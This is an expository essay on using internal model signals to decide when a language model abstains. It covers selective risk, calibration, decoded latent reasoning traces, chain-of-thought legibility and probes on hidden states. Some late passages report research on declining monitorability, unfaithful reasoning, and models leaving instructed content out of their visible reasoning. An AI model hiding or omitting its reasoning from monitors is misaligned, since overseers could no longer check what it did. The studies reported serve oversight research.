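# Using signals from inside a language model to decide when it should abstain

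## Abstention, confidence and what can be read inside a model

A language model will answer almost any question, including ones it gets wrong. A system built around the model can withhold some of its answers, which is called abstention, or deferral if a person answers instead. Both require estimating, for each answer, whether it is right. The estimate can come from the model's text, its output probabilities, or an internal signal, which is a number computed from the model's activations or circuits as it produces the answer.

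In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested nine model set-ups on 172 multiple-choice questions, and each set-up gave a probability for every option. They also tested a simple review rule that keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and passes the rest to a clinician. The rule would have kept a wrong answer to a question from Spain's national examination for specialist medical training. In that question, a woman with lupus has taken glucocorticoids for several months, her knee has hurt for three weeks, and her X-ray is normal. The candidate must choose the next investigation from five options. Microsoft-Decision-1, one of the models, chose a cell count and biochemistry of the joint fluid with a probability of 0.999, which is wrong according to the answer key.

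The same rule worked well for another model, Jev 1.13, which answered 93.0% of the Spanish questions correctly. The rule kept 130 of the model's 172 answers, and 98.5% of those were correct.

### Coverage and selective risk

A system of this kind is a selective predictor. For a question x it has an answer and a score s(x), and it gives the answer when s(x) reaches a threshold t. Otherwise it abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals when each has a known cost. The name "selective classification" and the trade-off between risk and coverage come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, preferred that trade-off to Chow's costs because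 costs are often hard to state (their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver). The designer instead names a tolerable error rate and answers as many questions as it allows. Two quantities describe the result:

- coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t), the share of questions the system answers;
- selective risk = P(s(x) ≥ t and the answer is wrong) / P(s(x) ≥ t), the error rate among the answers it gives.

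Here are ten invented answers, sorted by score. The third and fourth columns give the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is set at that row's score.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | right | 10% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | right | 30% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.84 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | right | 50% | 20% | 0.85 |
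| 0.60 | right | 60% | 17% | 0.80 |
| 0.46 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | right | 80% | 25% | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 0.55 |

With the threshold at 0.90, the system answers three questions, all correctly, so coverage is 30% and selective risk is zero. Three correct answers don't ensure a low error rate on future questions; that requires a statistical guarantee. With the threshold at 0.50, the system answers six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage doubles to 60% and selective risk rises to one in six, about 17%.

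The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For these ten answers, risk is zero up to 30% coverage, then jumps to 25% when the wrong answer with a score of 0.84 is included. The next two answers are right, which lowers risk to 17%. Risk then rises unevenly to 40% at full coverage, which is the model's error rate. An ideal score would rank all six right answers above the wrong ones, keeping risk at zero up to 60% coverage. An uninformative score would leave risk near 40% throughout. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the area between the actual curve and the ideal one as a single measure of how good a score is.

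### Ranking and calibration

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv state that a score for selective prediction has to rank the answers coherently but need not be a probability. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

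Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers scored 0.80 should be right. In the table, the scores average 0.60 and 60% of the answers are right, so the scores match accuracy overall. A proper check sorts many answers into bands by score and compares the average score with the accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Another common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

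The last column raises every score by halving its distance from 1. The answers keep the same order, so all 24 comparisons come out as before and AUROC stays at 0.83. But the average score is now 0.80 while the model is still right six times in ten, and the Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.22. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can change the Brier score.

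The change also makes the old threshold unreliable. A threshold of 0.90 now accepts four answers instead of three, and one of the four is wrong, so selective risk rises from zero to 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would restore the original selection. But an operator needs fresh labelled answers to find the new threshold, or even to notice that the old one has failed.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean estimate over the 87 valid problems was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 0.5 every time. The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher,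 and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes and the model chose the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 0.50 or higher, but the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

In a medical counterpart to the rheumatology study, Microsoft-Decision-1 answered 52 diagnostic case vignettes. Its probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811. But they averaged 0.730, while only 40.4% of its answers were correct. Of the 15 answers it scored at 0.90 or above, 11 were correct.

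### What a model computes before it writes

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

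After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into output probabilities, which sum to one. The model then outputs a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer (chain of thought), so every step has to be put into words. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how a model, once it settles on one token, loses whatever else the hidden state held, such as several plausible next steps. Latent reasoning avoids this conversion into words. Models trained with a method called Coconut feed the final hidden state directly back in as the next input, in place of a word's vector. CODI, a related method, trains a model to compress written reasoning into such vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026)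 writes the loop as h → g(h), where the model computes a hidden state h and passes it on either unchanged or through a learned function g. These rounds produce no text to read, and after a fixed number of them the model goes back to producing text.

### Confidently wrong

Output probabilities take almost no extra compute to obtain, and asking the model how sure it is takes only a little more. Either number can serve as s(x), but either can be high when the answer is wrong.

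An output probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular wording. If the same fact has several natural phrasings, the probability spreads across them even when the model is right. Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. It cannot help when the model makes the same mistake every time. When Phillips and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so the measure could not tell them apart. A small classifier using the model's hidden states gave them different scores.

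Errors like these do the most damage among the top-ranked answers, where a cautious system operates. On biomedical questions, the same researchers found no threshold on Ministral 8B's entropy-based scores that brought the error rate below 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of questions. But semantic entropy outperformed the classifier for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.813.

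A model's stated confidence is part of its output text, and it matches the model's accuracy in some tests but not in others. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and got 97.1% right, while Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8 and got 84.3% right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was much larger in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), where a Qwen model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.661 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. A classifier on the hidden states did better on every measure, although its performance also dropped on SimpleQA.

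One possible reason is that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. A model committed to a mistake would then report high confidence in it.

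Stated confidence can still be useful. In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model that wrote its probabilities out as text, gave a probability of 0.90 or more to 170 of the 172 examination answers and 23 of the 52 vignette answers, and every one of those answers was correct. An internal signal has to be compared with the best outside signal for the same model, which can be hard to beat when the model is strong.

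### Three kinds of legibility

Legibility is the degree to which a specified procedure can read meaningful content from a model's computation. It depends on the procedure, since one method may be able to interpret vectors that another cannot. Researchers have used three quite different procedures.

One approach is to decode a trace of the model's reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, took the vectors that Coconut and CODI models feed back to themselves and looked up which vocabulary tokens each vector most resembled. One of their arithmetic problems was to find the total time someone spent on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The closest matches at successive points in the latent reasoning included 30, 40 and 70, which are the steps of the standard solution in order. A person can check such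 a trace step by step. The presence of a verifiable trace can also serve as a confidence score, because they found one more often for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe used activations recorded after the model had read the question but before it had produced any of the answer. It reveals little about the model's computation, only that one direction in activation space separates upcoming correct answers from incorrect ones. It returns a number, with no intermediate steps that a person could check.

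The third procedure uses the structure of the model's computation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a model with substitutes built from sparse, more interpretable features. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of which features had influenced which others on the way to the output. A classifier then used statistics of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features, to predict whether the step was correct. They call this a white-box method, in contrast to gray-box methods, which read activations, and black-box methods, which use only the text or the output probabilities.

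A computation can be legible in only some of these ways. For example, a decoded trace may be readable but contain a wrong step, and a probe may predict errors well even when nobody can explain what the model did.

A signal from inside a language model is worth using to decide whether to show an answer if it leads to fewer errors than the model's output probability or stated confidence would when the system answers the same share of questions. It also has to remain reliable when the questions change, when developers retrain the model, and when training rewards the signal itself. In each case, the signal may still tend to rank correct answers above incorrect ones while the threshold for abstaining stops working, or both may fail.

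## Decoding a reasoning trace and treating it as evidence

The presence of a decoded reasoning trace is a useful abstention score only if traces are found much more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured this difference in small models that reason in vectors instead of words.

### Reasoning in vectors

The experiments used two base models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B (about a billion), and two methods of teaching them latent reasoning. One method, Coconut, starts with a model that writes out its steps. Each training stage replaces another written step with latent tokens (hidden states that the model feeds back to itself), until no written steps remain.

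CODI trains the same model in two modes at once, one with written reasoning and one with latent tokens. A penalty pulls the two computations together just before the answer. Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, give the penalty as

(1/L) Σ |h_written − h_latent|

where the sum runs over the model's L layers and each h is the hidden state at the last token before the answer. In "The answer is: 5", that token is the colon.

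At test time, both kinds of model read the question, run through six latent tokens and then write the answer. CODI also sends each hidden state through a small trained network before feeding it back.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read latent tokens using vocabulary projection, which multiplies each one by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words. They kept the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position. In the crossword and sudoku problem, the positions between those that decoded to 30, 40 and 70 held unrelated tokens such as "whereas" and end-of-text markers.

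The method can only find content that fits in a single token, so it misses numbers that the model splits into several tokens. It also misses anything stored in directions that don't align with tokens in the vocabulary.

### Whether the model needs its latent tokens

If a model's answer doesn't depend on its latent tokens, a trace decoded from them is poor evidence about the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore stopped the latent reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed. In one of their examples, a man draws five pails of water every morning and six every afternoon, each pail holds five litres, and the correct answer is 55. The model answered 85 with no latent tokens or one, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 with four or more, so it needed four of its six tokens to reach the correct answer stably.

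Coconut and CODI models needed almost none of their latent tokens on two sets of logic puzzles, which give a list of rules such as "every yumpus is a terpus" and ask which category a creature belongs to. On average, these models settled on their final answer after 4% of their latent tokens or fewer, whereas models that write out their reasoning needed about half of their steps or more. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent token with an average over other problems, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

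A shortcut in one of the puzzle sets may explain part of this. A model can solve every puzzle in that set by picking, at each step, the candidate category that belongs to the most other categories, so it only needs to count which candidate's name appears most often. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by exploring many paths in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point to a separate experiment that found this parallel search in models trained from scratch on latent reasoning, but not in models fine-tuned for it.

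Arithmetic was different. The test set, GSM8k-Aug, consists of school word problems with worked solutions written as equations.

| Model | Accuracy | Latent tokens needed for a stable answer | Accuracy lost with averaged latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 69% | 26.0 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 54% | 31.5 points |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7% | 23% | 5.8 points |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0% | 38% | 25.0 points |

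Three of the four models lose close to half of their accuracy or more without the latent tokens for the problem they are solving. Coconut on Llama loses much less.

A model can depend on latent tokens without performing better because of them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes shared the same training data. Coconut on GPT-2 solved 22.1% of the arithmetic problems with latent tokens and 22.4% without any reasoning. Latent tokens raised CODI's score by 5.9 points on GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 on Llama.

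### Searching for a known solution

Their first decoding method, backtracking search, starts with a worked solution (a gold trace) and checks whether its numbers appear in the latent tokens in an order that could produce the answer. For the crossword problem, the search starts at the answer, 70, and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. The gold trace counts as found if every number appears among the top ten tokens at some position before the result that depends on it. The search ignores operators such as plus and times because the models rarely encode them in a readable form.

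For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the original worked solution behind 54% of right answers. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the search could also take numbers directly from the question, so that only the intermediate results had to appear in the latent tokens. The other three models mostly encode results without the numbers that went into them. The search found a gold trace for 65% to 71% of their right answers when it could use numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it could not.

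A search this permissive might succeed by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to unrelated problems. They found even the best of five such solutions only 2% to 8% of the time. The latent tokens therefore carry the steps of the particular problem.

Gold traces also appeared behind 24% to 36% of wrong answers, so finding the right steps in the latent tokens doesn't show that the model followed them. In one of these problems, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The right steps, 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60, were both in the latent tokens, but 60 ranked only sixth at the answer position. Coconut on GPT-2 had added 40 to 100 and answered 140.

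The test itself also creates part of the gap between right and wrong answers. The search stops immediately unless the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This condition is always met when the model is right, but it is met for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers. Dividing the rates for wrong answers by these shares suggests that, when the correct answer was in the top ten, the search found a gold trace between 43% and 77% of the time. This is a rough calculation from the published ranges, and it makes the contrast with right answers look smaller.

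Backtracking cannot help a deployed system decide whether to abstain, because anyone who has the worked solution already knows the answer.

### Recovering a trace without the solution

Forward chaining, their second method, needs no gold trace. It treats the top-ranked whole number at each latent token as the result of some step, then tries every way of producing that number from the numbers in the question, earlier results and nearby decoded numbers. Usually several candidate steps fit, so it tests them by editing the question.

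In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals for counting fast. His friend Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The task is to find how many medals were given out. Izzy has 22 − 5 = 17 medals, so together they have 22 + 17 = 39, and the total is 39 × 10 = 390.

In CODI on Llama, the top whole number decoded at the third latent token was 17. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 give 17. For each candidate calculation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed one number in the question at a time, ran the model again and compared the newly decoded number with the result that calculation would give.

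| Change to the question | Expected from 22 − 5 | Expected from 5 + 22 − 10 | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | not tried | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | not tried | 7 | 17 |

The step 22 − 5 passes all three checks, and 5 + 22 − 10 passes one. At the fifth latent token, 22 + 17 = 39 also passes all three. The last step, 39 × 10 = 390, passes two. The method then works back from the answer and joins the steps into a trace. A trace counts as verified if every step in it does. This one is verified if each step must pass one or two checks, but not if each must pass all three.

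A real step can fail a check because the model answers the edited question incorrectly. When the question was edited to give Ali 21 medals, the latent tokens still gave the correct 16 and 37, but the model answered 367 instead of 370. Conversely, the incorrect candidate passed a check because it also contains 22 with a plus sign. The loosest setting would have accepted it if the search had found no better candidate.

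Verification checks only what the model calculated, not whether that was the right calculation. If forward chaining recovered 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 + 40 = 140 for Bailey's money, every step could pass, because the numbers would change as expected. The score would then favour a wrong answer. A person reading the trace would have a good chance of noticing that the model had added where it should have subtracted.

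### What a verified trace is worth

For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining verified a trace behind 93% of right answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers.

Bayes' rule turns such rates into the chance that an answer with a trace is right. The model is right 33% of the time overall. Because the gap is never more than 62 points, at least 31% of wrong answers have a trace at the loosest setting. With exactly 31%:

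P(right | trace) = (0.93 × 0.33) / (0.93 × 0.33 + 0.31 × 0.67) ≈ 0.60

A verified trace would raise the chance of a right answer from 33% to about 60%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not make this calculation. The table below extends it to the other two settings.

| Checks each step must pass | Right answers with a trace | Wrong answers with a trace, at least | Chance that an answer with a trace is right, at most |
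|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% | 31% | 60% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% | 22% | 65% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% | 5% | 87% |

The gap reaches 62 points in at least one row, so at least one figure in the last column is close to exact, and the others may be too high. A trace is good evidence if the largest gap occurs at the strictest setting. If it occurs at the loosest, at least four in ten answers with a trace are wrong at that setting.

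Used as an abstention rule, the loosest setting would have the model answer about 51% of the questions with a selective risk of about 40%, compared with 67% if it answered everything. A score with only two values, trace or no trace, has an AUROC of one half plus half the gap (counting ties as half), so a 62-point gap gives 0.81. The score ranks answers fairly well, but the accepted answers would still be too unreliable for most purposes because the model is wrong so often. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, an answer with a trace would have a 96% chance of being right.

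A missing trace is more informative. At the loosest setting and with the full 62-point gap, an answer without a trace has about a 5% chance of being correct. At the strictest setting, the chance is about 15%, because a third of correct answers have no verified trace.

These figures come from two different sets of problems. The 33% accuracy is for all 1,319 test problems, while forward chaining ran on 460 that suited the method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also do not compare the trace with the model's output probability, which would take far less computation. Forward chaining runs three edited questions for each candidate step, so a three-step solution takes at least nine runs even if every first guess is correct.

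### Where decoding stops working

Each step in the 460 problems had to be a fixed function of its inputs, drawn from a small known set of operations. The numbers had to be single tokens and all different. Each step also had to depend, directly or through earlier steps, on a number in the question, because otherwise there would be nothing to edit. A question that relies on remembered facts fails this last condition, and one whose steps result in "true" or "false" has too few distinct results. Most questions that people would want a system to hand over to an expert are of these kinds.

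Traces of longer solutions are also harder to find. Backtracking search found gold traces for 99% of Coconut's right answers on GPT-2 when the solution had two steps, and for 38% when it had five. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. A rule that abstains when no trace is found would therefore withhold many right answers to long problems.

Some of these failures come from the search rather than the model. In a problem about three people's crabs, the worked solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut's latent tokens held 36 and 46, followed by the total of 122, which fits adding all three numbers at once. Those steps were valid, but the search failed because it required the intermediate result 76. Other failures may reflect a real shortcut by the model. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave CODI tasks with only one valid sequence of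 steps. On short sequences, the model stored the intermediate results. On longer ones, it often kept only the late results and combined them with the last input while producing the answer. They also found that even this partial computation can break down when conditions such as the difficulty of training change.

Decoding doesn't get easier as the base model grows. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model changed CODI's rate of verified traces by 8 points at most, but cut Coconut's by as much as 49. Coconut on Llama also lost only 5.8 points of accuracy with averaged latent tokens. It seems to do more of its computation outside the latent tokens, and this method decodes only those tokens.

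The training data probably helps a lot too. Both Coconut and CODI learned from worked solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the readable traces may be a product of that. The solutions in GSM8k-Aug consist only of equations, which suits a method that looks for numbers. Kuzina and colleagues compared it with a version whose solutions are written in ordinary sentences. With sentences, CODI's accuracy on Llama 3.2 1B fell from 55.6% to 49.7%, and Coconut's fell from 45.3% to 27.2%. On the smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B, CODI's fell from 37.5% to 20.2%, well below the 31.5% of a model trained to answer without any reasoning. Citing earlier research, they add that models trained on longer, sentence-like reasoning have more fragile internal readouts.

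Their method, KAVA, largely avoids the loss of accuracy, scoring 56.5% with equations and 55.7% with sentences on the same Llama model. As a model writes out its reasoning, its attention layers store a record of each token for later tokens to use. KAVA compresses this record and trains the latent tokens to match the result. The compression discards different entries in different parts of the model, so what remains no longer corresponds to particular words. A model trained this way could reason well without leaving one readable number per step. Accuracy and decodability may therefore diverge as latent reasoning improves, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether they do.

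Even a fully verified trace doesn't establish that the model used it to reach its answer. Editing the question shows that the decoded number depends on the numbers in the question, but the model could compute the same quantity twice and use only the copy that the method doesn't read. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the latent token itself, for example by swapping in one from another problem (activation patching). Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite one such experiment on CODI, which confirmed that the model needs the stored results. Chang, Bai and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, also ran causal tests and concluded that latent vectors hold compressed but faithful representations of reasoning steps. So in many cases the model probably does use the decoded numbers. But an abstention rule has to judge individual answers, and neither result guarantees that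 the model used the decoded trace for a particular answer.

### When the reasoning is in words

Most reasoning models still write out their steps, so the steps don't need to be decoded. But the text can be garbled, and even fluent text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that three open models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning. Their final responses were still coherent, so a reader couldn't detect the illegible reasoning from the response alone. Claude models wrote much more legible reasoning.

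Garbled reasoning is hard to use as a warning of a wrong answer, partly because garbling can depend on how a model is served. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a short research note, reran Jose's test of R1 on hard science questions and changed only the company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Both hosts appear to have run the model at the same numerical precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. An abstention threshold based on legibility and set with one host could therefore work quite differently with another.

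Legibility is itself hard to measure, because researchers usually ask another language model to grade the text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the limits of this grading and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

A fluent reasoning trace may still be unfaithful, meaning that the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer. Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that this gives them any incentive to write faithful reasoning (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). Kuzina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models did better on reasoning tasks when they produced meaningless filler tokens before answering, because the extra tokens gave them more computation.

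*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a completed chain of reasoning mostly copies the answer stated in the text, such as a closing "the answer is 12", and makes less use of the steps before it. Under this hypothesis, the model's final answer is approximately f(q, a), a function of only the question q and the stated answer a. The model may still have needed the steps while it was writing them.

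The hypothesis matters for a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers corrupt part of a reasoning trace and see whether the final answer changes. If the hypothesis is right, the result depends heavily on whether the corruption changes the answer stated in the trace. A model could ignore a corrupted step because it never used that step, or because the stated answer further down was intact. The hypothesis would also mean that someone who finds an error in the middle of a trace can't be sure it affected the final answer.

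Sometimes a model reaches the right result in its reasoning but gives a wrong answer. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a case in which the model misread the problem early on, went down several false paths, corrected itself and reached the right result, then answered incorrectly. Such cases are rare. More often, when a model got a school arithmetic problem wrong, its attention from the answer back to the reasoning was irregular and fragmented. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, so this pattern is an internal signal of how the model used its reasoning, which cannot be seen from the text alone.

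### Right answers without visible steps

A rule that treats a missing trace as a warning assumes that hard questions need visible work. That assumption is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are declining faster than they had expected.

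One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the estimated limit was about 6 minutes. A system that abstained whenever such a model showed no working would discard correct answers to hard problems.

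Models can also chain facts together without writing out the steps. A two-hop question, such as where a book's author was born, requires one fact to look up another. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that recent models can answer two-hop and even three-hop questions this way. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so the test counted any response that came back with reasoning as incorrect. There was still a small chance that the model had reasoned and the service hadn't returned the text. An operator who buys access to a model through such a service also can't be sure that a missing trace means the model didn't reason.

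A tidy reasoning trace may also omit a step that mattered. AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies to models given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

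Vocabulary projection as Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it does not carry over directly to these models, because they have no separate latent tokens to decode. Their unwritten reasoning takes place in the layers that process the question and produce the answer. Researchers can project hidden states from those layers onto the vocabulary too, but nobody has trained the layers to hold one step at a time. A probe needs only hidden states and a record of which answers were right.

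## Predicting correctness with probes on hidden states

A probe turns a hidden state into a single number, so it can score answers that leave no readable steps behind. Building one takes five steps:

1. Give the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position for each question.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
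5. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in fitting it.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w·h, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The estimated chance of a right answer is 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2.

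Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states for right answers and for wrong answers, then subtracted the wrong-answer average from the right-answer average to get w. A new hidden state h gets the score (h − m)·w / ‖w‖, where m is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new state of (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3, which is positive, so it falls on the side of the right answers. These scores can be used to rank answers, but they aren't probabilities.

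How well a probe predicts correctness depends on which layer it reads. In one study of six models, probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) also found the best signals in middle layers, in models that answer questions about text in images. Researchers have to choose the layer without looking at the test questions, because picking the one that happens to do best on them would make the probe look better than it is.

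### Whether a model knows what it knows

Work on this question largely starts with Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model with 52 billion parameters, then trained the model to predict the share that were right, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know". A small extra output layer produced this prediction, but they trained the whole model along with that layer, so P(IK) isn't a probe on an unchanged model.

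They then tested P(IK) on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks in the table. Neither version was trained on the school word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
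| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

In the arithmetic row, the trivia-only version ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by more than three quarters. On passage completion, the trivia-only version gave low probabilities to almost everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5, and using a threshold set on trivia would probably have withheld most of the model's right answers.

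P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They acknowledged that a score like this may partly measure how hard a question is for any model.

Most later researchers have left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its hidden states. This takes much less compute, and it works on any model whose weights are available.

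### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probe on the hidden state at the last token of each trivia question, then tested it on five other kinds of question. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only the text of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
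|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe for five of the six models. It had probably learned which topics the model often gets wrong, which helps little on other kinds of question. The probe did much better than the classifier on simple factual questions and sums. On these questions, stated confidence clearly beat the probe only once, for Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums (0.913 against 0.835).

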